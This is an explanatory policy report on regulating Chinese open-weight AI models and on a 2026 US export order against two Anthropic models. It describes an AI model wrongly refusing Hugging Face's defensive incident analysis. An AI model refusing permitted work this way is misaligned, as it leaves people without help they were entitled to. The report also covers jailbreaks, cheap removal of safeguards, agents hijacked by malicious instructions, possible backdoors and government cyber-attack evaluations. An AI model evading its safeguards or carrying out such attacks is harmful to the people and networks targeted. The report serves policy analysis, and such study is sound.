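China has kept the Interim Measures and added more specific rules. Since 1 September 2025, people who post AI-generated content online have had to declare and label it. This is one of the few duties that apply directly to users. Rules for AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The CAC registered one such service in September or October.

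China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said in July that it would speed up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Such a law could extend the government's oversight to models that developers use only internally, which the Interim Measures do not cover.

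## Chinese open-weight models in the United States

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less to use than comparable American models. Eleven days later Moonshot published the weights, so anyone could download the model, alter it and run it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that officials in Washington responded by accusing Moonshot of copying an American model and discussing ways to keep Chinese models out of American companies.

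The United States is the home country of most frontier developers but a country of use for Chinese models. It has nothing like China's registration rule, and at the start of December 2026 its restrictions on Chinese models were narrow. By then many American companies had built these models into their products, often without their customers knowing.

### After the download

Removing a chatbot from app stores, as happened to DeepSeek's in South Korea, or blocking its website does not affect weights that people have already downloaded. If a hospital in Ohio runs K3 on its own computers, it sends nothing to Moonshot. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article in favour of restrictions, accepts that running a model locally gives users some protection, because no data goes to China and nobody in Beijing can interfere with the connection.

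The same independence makes mistakes hard to correct. If American testers found a dangerous flaw in K3, Moonshot could fix it in the next version but could not change the hospital's copy. The US government could order the hospital to delete its copy, but only if it knew the hospital had one. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), acknowledged in August that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

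K3's size makes it somewhat easier to police than this suggests. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and NVIDIA, the American chip company, lists its weights in a four-bit format, which takes half a byte per parameter:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An ordinary computer does not have enough memory to hold K3, so most people who want to use it will need a company with a data centre to run it for them. The US government can give orders to such a company if it is American. Many smaller open-weight models run on a single office computer, and their users are much harder to find.

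The government could also regulate K3 through its licence. A company that sells access to AI models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The government could forbid American cloud companies from signing such agreements much more easily than it could track down copies of the model. The licence requirement would probably also disqualify K3 from the EU's open-source exemption.

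Altered versions of a model are harder to trace than exact copies. They can have different names, publishers and safeguards from the original, and their users may not know which model they came from. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026, people had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face.

### Cursor's Composer 2

The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its programming tool Cursor, on a base model from the Kimi family, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anysphere sold Composer 2 as its own model. The public learned about the Kimi base model only after an independent developer identified it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

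A programmer who used Composer 2 was dealing with an American company, Anysphere. The US government had no direct power over Moonshot, but it could have ordered Anysphere to test the model, replace it or disclose its origin. It could also have put pressure on Anysphere's customers. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the commerce secretary in July that large defence contractors were using Cursor to build software for the Department of War (Cotton (2026)). By then SpaceX, itself a major government contractor, was due to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot.

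A ban on Chinese models would have to specify whether it covered models like Composer 2. If it covered only models that Chinese companies release under their own names, anyone could avoid it by adapting and renaming a model. But a contractor could unknowingly break a ban that covered everything derived from a Chinese model. The EU's one-third test helps determine who is responsible for a modified model, but it doesn't measure how much the original developer's training still affects the model's behaviour.

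Two committees of the House of Representatives have proposed a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. These measures would help customers only if companies disclosed their models truthfully. To detect a false disclosure, somebody would have to examine the model, as the independent developer did with Composer 2.

### How much American companies use Chinese models

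The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party began investigating in April 2026 and published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. They examined documents from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, and received classified briefings. They present the three companies as examples of a wider risk, rather than as lawbreakers.

Bot Mutiny summarises what the committees learned about Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models and made significant use of them, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

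The committees' best figure for the whole economy is that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. This shows that Chinese models are popular, but it does not measure their use in the United States. A company may download a model many times and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of customers. Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but the committees say that much of this use is hard to track.

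### What government testers found

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, to evaluate frontier models from China. NIST, which houses CAISI, says the centre's tasks include looking for security vulnerabilities and signs of foreign influence.

CAISI's first published evaluation, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models. It compared them with leading American models on 19 benchmarks and found the DeepSeek models considerably worse, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That November, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but behind the leading American models. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

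Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was closer. When it came out in June 2026, its overall abilities were similar to those of an American model from the previous December, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of one from February (CAISI (2026)).

#### The test of Kimi K3

CAISI and Britain's AISI tested K3 together and published their results on 23 July, a week after K3's release and four days before Moonshot published the weights. They could test K3 before the weights were out because it was already available as an online service, but they had no power to delay publication of the weights.

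*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, the testers gave each model 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards turning each flaw into a working attack. In the second, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

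| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed network attacks, out of 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Browser flaws used to take full control of the target, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was therefore well behind the best American models but clearly better than GLM-5.2, which was a month older. The testers concluded from its one complete attack that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder, because the simulated one had nobody defending it, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route through. The testers called their results preliminary because they could run only some of their usual tests on K3.

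The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The public versions of the American models would often refuse criminal requests that K3 would accept, so K3's disadvantage for criminals is smaller than the gap in ability suggests.

#### GLM-5.3 and the shrinking gap

In September, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model. Researchers at Anthropic agreed that it was highly capable and reported that attackers could usually get around its safeguards with simple techniques (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and has an interest in such a finding, but CAISI's evidence on the model's abilities does not depend on Anthropic.

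CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, so better safeguards would not solve the problem. The House committees put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

The committees' chairmen wrote that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Other estimates are close to six months. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind.

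The frontier has moved so quickly that a model half a year behind it can now do serious damage, which supports the chairmen's case better than the exact length of the lag does. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than how far they trail American ones. AISI has called the growing hacking abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

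### Findings about particular models

People debating a ban often generalize from one model's result to all Chinese models. CNAS, for example, wrote in June 2026 that agents based on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from CAISI's 2025 evaluation, so it applies to the DeepSeek versions available then. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to this kind of hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

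*Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak". It cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. K3's failure to refuse CAISI's hacking tasks also supports that description, but CAISI called GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security "mixed".

Claims about unsafe code have also broadened from one model to many. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The House committees said only that researchers had found such problems in "some" Chinese models. Cotton, citing separate research by the consultancy Booz Allen, wrote that "Chinese models" in general produce worse code when the user is American.

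The evidence of political bias covers more models. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, CAISI has found that Chinese models' outputs match the Communist Party's positions more closely with every new model, in several languages. Running a model in the United States does not remove this bias, because it is in the weights. The bias may hardly matter to a company that summarises complaints about late deliveries, but a school that uses the model to teach history should worry about it.

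Cotton also warns that Chinese models may contain backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that somebody can trigger later. He notes that checking a model gives only limited assurance that it has none. This is a reason to keep untrusted models out of weapons software, but not evidence that anyone has put a backdoor in Kimi or Qwen.

### The advisory on copying American models

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale. In distillation, a developer asks somebody else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The six developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu.

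NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) estimates that Chinese developers took billions of tokens through distillation, using resellers to get around American companies' restrictions on Chinese users. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

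Moonshot had already denied distilling K3 from other models. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought in July that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to make a difference to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and K3 followed in mid-July. But developers can use another model's answers late in training, so the timing makes the accusation less plausible without disproving it.

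Elsewhere in the advisory, the agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind. The error does not refute their main accusation, but it is a reason for some caution about the details.

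Even if everything the agencies say is correct, distillation does not make a model unsafe to use. They advise American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly degrade the answers those accounts receive and share information with one another. The advisory is a much stronger argument for tighter control of access to American models than for a ban on downloading Chinese ones.

### The South Korean bank attacks

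The House committees call a series of attacks on South Korean banks an "early warning". The attacks came to light on 30 September 2026. A week later, the authorities knew of at least seven affected institutions and 68,000 people whose data the attacker had exposed (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By mid-October, the count was 16 financial firms and about 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

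The attacker used AI models to direct ARTEX, a freely available Chinese tool for testing network security. CrowdStrike believes the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but nobody had identified the person or group when it reported in October (The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026)).

*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike found the attacker had used Chinese models from DeepSeek and Zhipu as well as two American products, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The case is therefore good evidence that AI lets criminals attack many banks quickly, but weaker evidence that Chinese models are to blame. However, an American company can close a criminal's account when it notices the abuse, while nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model.

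An American ban on Chinese models would not have protected the banks, because the attacker was apparently outside the United States and could have downloaded the weights from anywhere. A similar attacker could target an American bank that had never used a Chinese model. South Korea's regulators could do more about the banks' defences. By 8 October, they had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed.

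### The options in American law

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that the administration considered several restrictions in 2025, but officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of them. Some of those officials have since left, and K3's release revived the ideas in July 2026.

| Option | Who would have to comply | In 2025 | By late November 2026 |
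|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and their contractors | Members of Congress introduced a bill | Partly in force: the Department of War bars DeepSeek |
| Entity List | Companies that export to a listed developer | Officials considered adding several Chinese labs, then dropped the idea | Zhipu is on the list |
| Supply-chain rules | Cloud companies and other suppliers | Officials circulated draft rules, then dropped them | Proposed again |
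| Liability for hosts | Companies that run Chinese models for others | Officials considered an executive order, then dropped it | Discussed, with no order in force |
| Testing every model | All developers of powerful models | CAISI tested Chinese models without power to block them | Proposed as a condition of sale |

#### Procurement bans

The government can refuse to buy products that contain Chinese models and require its contractors to do the same. This is the easiest restriction to enforce, because a contractor that breaks the rule can lose its contract. Cotton said in July that the Department of War already barred its own staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and that other agencies had blocked it internally. He wanted the government to extend the ban to more Chinese models and to all federal contractors.

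The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese companies' models unless officials approve an exception, MeriTalk reports. The House committees went further in November and recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

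A procurement ban would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen. But many software companies sell to both the government and private customers, and might drop Chinese models from all their products to avoid maintaining two versions.

#### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with certain goods, software or technology without a licence. Zhipu's case suggests that adding Chinese labs to the list would not cut off American access to them, although Axios' source said it effectively would. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, and according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the American programming tools Cursor and Windsurf had also integrated Zhipu's models.

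The list controls exports, so it does not stop a company in Ohio from downloading GLM-5.2, which is an import. Listing Moonshot could still deter an American cloud company from signing the agreement that K3's licence requires, either because the company would have to share technology or because it feared trouble with the US government. Listing also makes it harder for a developer to buy American chips, which could slow work on its next model.

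#### Supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology that it considers a security risk to American supply chains. In June 2024 it used this power to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could make the company cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 it applied the power to a whole category of technology, with a rule on connected cars that covered any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

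*Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains how the department could follow either example. It could ban one developer's models, such as Moonshot's, or define the types of model and use that it would restrict for every Chinese developer. In either case, the department could stop American companies from hosting the models or sending requests to computers in China. War on the Rocks suggests a milder use of the same power, requiring sites that distribute models to document each model's origin and scan it for signs of tampering.

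Such rules would work well against large cloud companies but much less well against a start-up that downloaded Qwen last year and runs it on its own machines.

#### Liability for hosts

In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Nobody can honestly guarantee the security of any current model, so cautious companies would probably have stopped hosting Chinese ones, and the order would have worked much like a ban without being called one.

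A narrower rule could make hosts liable only if they failed to do reasonable tests. Hosts do little public testing now. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* found only one case of a major cloud company saying it had tested a Chinese model, when Microsoft began offering DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now tells customers it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, and that customers must assess the risks themselves. A customer as small as a dental practice cannot do that, though a large bank may be able to.

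#### Testing every model

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all powerful models, American or Chinese, to pass tests before companies can offer them in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. The government could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw. One bill, the Great American AI Act, would put CAISI in charge of a network of approved auditors.

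Chinese developers might refuse to take part in testing, but testers don't need their permission once the weights are public. The more serious difficulty is restricting an open-weight model that fails. The government could bar American companies from offering the model, but people could still download it from a site abroad, and the government could not withdraw the copies people already had.

Speed therefore matters. CAISI published its results for K3 a week after the model's release, but took a month for GLM-5.2. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week in 2025, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. CNAS wants risk assessments within 72 hours, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay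 for regular testing.

### The arguments over a ban

#### Dependence and cost

The House chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American phone companies bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, even though another House committee had warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen fear that Chinese models will become as deeply embedded and be harder to find.

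DoorDash's experience suggests that Chinese models are often easier to replace than Huawei equipment. The company told the committees that it could move most uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, though one model that was part of a larger system could take up to six months to replace. This supports acting early in the few places where a model is hard to remove, but gives little support for treating every use of a Chinese model like Huawei equipment.

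The chairmen also worry that Chinese developers will raise prices or change their licences once companies depend on their models, and that Beijing may restrict foreign access to China's best models. Open weights offer some protection, because if Moonshot changed its terms, a company could normally keep using the version it had already downloaded under the old licence. But it would lose access to new versions, and its old copy would gradually become outdated.

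A ban would immediately disadvantage companies that use Chinese models. In a letter to DoorDash, Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar accepted that companies choose these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise, and because they reduce dependence on a few American suppliers (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026)). The savings depend on the model. CAISI found in 2025 that the DeepSeek models it tested were less cost-effective than American ones, because a cheap model that needs more attempts can cost more per task.

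#### Competition

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI from outside the government, thinks the leading American labs want the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. An Axios source said that every three to five months, the labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models.

The companies' public positions are more varied. In July, 179 AI companies signed a letter urging the government to preserve access to open models, and OpenAI and Google later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and policies to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models.

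A ban would help American developers that sell access to closed models, so their warnings about Chinese models deserve some scepticism. Airbnb and DoorDash also have a reason to play down the risks, because they save money by using Chinese models. Independent tests are useful partly because they let the government judge the models without relying on either group.

A ban might instead help American developers of open-weight models by removing their cheapest rivals. But the House committees found that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones, so after a ban American companies would have to accept weaker models or pay for closed ones until better alternatives arrived. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill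 to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The accusation of copying could also support trade measures. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that American developers should take their complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude goods that infringe intellectual property, instead of asking for national security measures. The commission may not be able to exclude model weights, however, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that its power covers physical goods but not data sent over the internet.

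#### Free speech

American courts have treated computer source code as speech, so the Constitution can protect its publication. Courts have not settled whether this protection extends to weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, would have a weaker claim than an American who wanted to download or publish its model.

The Supreme Court has recognised that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda. In 1965 it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist publications from abroad. A ban on Chinese models that officials justified by citing the models' political answers would face the same objection.

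A ban based on security would be easier to defend. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or lose access to the country, mainly because the app collected data about Americans that China could obtain. The government could make the same argument about DeepSeek's app, but not about a copy of K3 that sends no data to China. To ban such a copy, the government would have to cite other dangers, such as unsafe code.

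Officials have suggested declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that law does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". This exception helped defeat President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. The supply-chain rules draw on the same law, so a company that challenged them could argue that published weights are informational materials too. Procurement bans avoid most of these problems, because the government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict what private companies use.

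#### Use by defenders

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. It refused because its safeguards wrongly flagged their questions as attempted hacking. The staff then completed the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers. A ban on Chinese models would have removed that option during the emergency.

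Because Hugging Face's staff ran the model themselves, they also did not have to send sensitive information about the break-in to another company. Zhipu has justified releasing GLM-5.3 by citing the defensive value of open models, and has offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic's researchers criticised the model's safeguards but accepted that its abilities could benefit defenders.

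Attackers can use GLM-5.3 too, and defenders may not gain as much from it. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a hospital has to repair all the serious ones and may be unable to shut down its systems to do so. But an American ban would mostly affect people who obey American law, so the hospital's security staff would lose access to the model while criminals abroad could keep using it.

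American developers could reduce the need for Chinese models by giving verified security staff access to versions that don't refuse such requests. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's experience suggests such access needs to be in place before an attack begins. The House committees also want the United States to develop its own open-weight models, which defenders could run without relying on a Chinese developer or needing an American company's permission.

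## The US order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The order lasted until 30 June. It was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

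Italy, Britain and the EU had to put pressure on developers based abroad. The Commerce Department was dealing with a domestic company, which complied within hours. Many people who lost access lived in countries that had no part in the decision.

### The jailbreak

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

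Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent a letter stating that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

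The administration's reasons came out mainly through the press and social media. David Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, according to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (FOX Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

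Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and the flaws the model found were minor and already known. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

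If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used one of the other models. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government never published evidence that outsiders could use to compare the two accounts. Anthropic also accepted that somebody would probably find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Officials may have seen the narrow jailbreak as a sign that a more serious one would follow.

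Even so, the order was a poor match for the problem. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The organisations using Mythos 5 did not need a jailbreak, because Anthropic had given them a version with fewer safeguards. The order singled out foreigners because the Commerce Department was using export law, which controls what foreigners can obtain.

In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people in the industry saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. The administration's concern extended beyond Anthropic, since OpenAI's models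 also went through government reviews that month, but only Anthropic is known to have received an export order.

### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so Anthropic no longer had to check each user's nationality, only whether their employer was on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

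Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that the government's own testers, CAISI, tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the government issued the order, and found both extraordinarily strong.

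Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give the government more access to future models before release, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

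Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of American organisations. The licence requirement was gone, but the company was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### How using a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. It can add a technology to a public list, which takes time, or send one company a confidential "is-informed" letter. The letter requires the company to get a licence for a particular export, and takes effect immediately without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular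 customers in China.

American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". For example, if an Indian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa reads the plans for a controlled machine, that can count as an export to India, because she could take the technology home. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents.

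The order applied this reasoning to a chatbot. If the same engineer typed a question into Fable 5, Anthropic would be exporting the model to India, even though she and Anthropic's computers were in the United States. The order also covered foreign engineers at Anthropic, including some who might have helped repair the safeguards.

It also left Anthropic with almost no way to cut off only foreign users. Anthropic could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, though people can disguise their location. But it could not have told from an address whether somebody in San Francisco was American, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that people do not normally give their nationality when they sign up for such services.

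Before June, companies had good reason to think that export law did not cover this kind of use. The Commerce Department said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreigner who uses software over the internet does not receive an export unless the underlying technology or source code is also transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill had not become law by June, and its passage in the House suggests that the department did not clearly have this power already.

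### Was the order lawful?

The answer may depend on whether the department was controlling the model's weights, its answers or any use of it.

The government's case is strongest for the weights. Anyone who obtains them can run the model, so giving them to a foreigner looks much like handing over the plans for a machine. But people who use Fable 5 through a website or an API never receive the weights. An order limited to weights would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff but hardly any customers.

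Rozenshtein thinks the government could also argue that some answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and those items can include tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote part of such a tool for a foreigner, that answer might be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not identify which controlled items the answers might help someone build. Most requests to general-purpose models have nothing to do with weapons.

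To ban all foreign use, the department needed to show that using a model is equivalent to receiving it. It could have argued that foreign developers might copy the model by distillation, and the later accusation against Moonshot makes this more plausible than it may have seemed in June. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the finished program. Giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program does not count as a deemed export, even though they could work out the source code from it. Distillation also requires asking the model a huge number of questions, so the risk of distillation might justify limits on suspicious bulk users, but not a ban on ordinary users such as a translator in Lisbon.

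The order's worldwide reach was another weakness. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns the risk that technology will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some basis for this concern, but knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

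The other provision allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that they said this provision required (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026)). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them.

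*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, presents the government's case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that they exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. This is a good argument for bringing such models under export law, but a weaker one for the claim that the existing rules cover someone who only sends questions to a model.

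No court resolved the dispute over the order before it ended. Anthropic obeyed without suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It said the harm to its business was "existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). The government lifted the order a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

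The department could therefore send a similar letter to Anthropic or another developer and rely on the same arguments. A developer that thought the letter unlawful would probably still switch off its model before going to court, because its managers could face criminal penalties. The order's legal weakness would do little to help users abroad in the first few weeks.

Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law. Mayer Brown suggests the department could at least publish the technical features that concern it, so developers would know in advance which models might need a licence.

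### What foreign users lost

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A company using Fable 5 to write reports could switch to Opus and accept somewhat worse results. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had more work to do, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to check whether any of their tools called the model automatically.

Cybersecurity teams lost more, because Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order cut off partners in allied countries who were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AISI lost access to both models while evaluating them.

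The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the organisations that lost access to Mythos, but also says ENISA was still negotiating for access.

The British government, then led by Keir Starmer, spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. According to The Next Web, a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The EU also held talks with Washington. Neither could regain access to the models by negotiating with Anthropic, because the company would have broken American law by agreeing.

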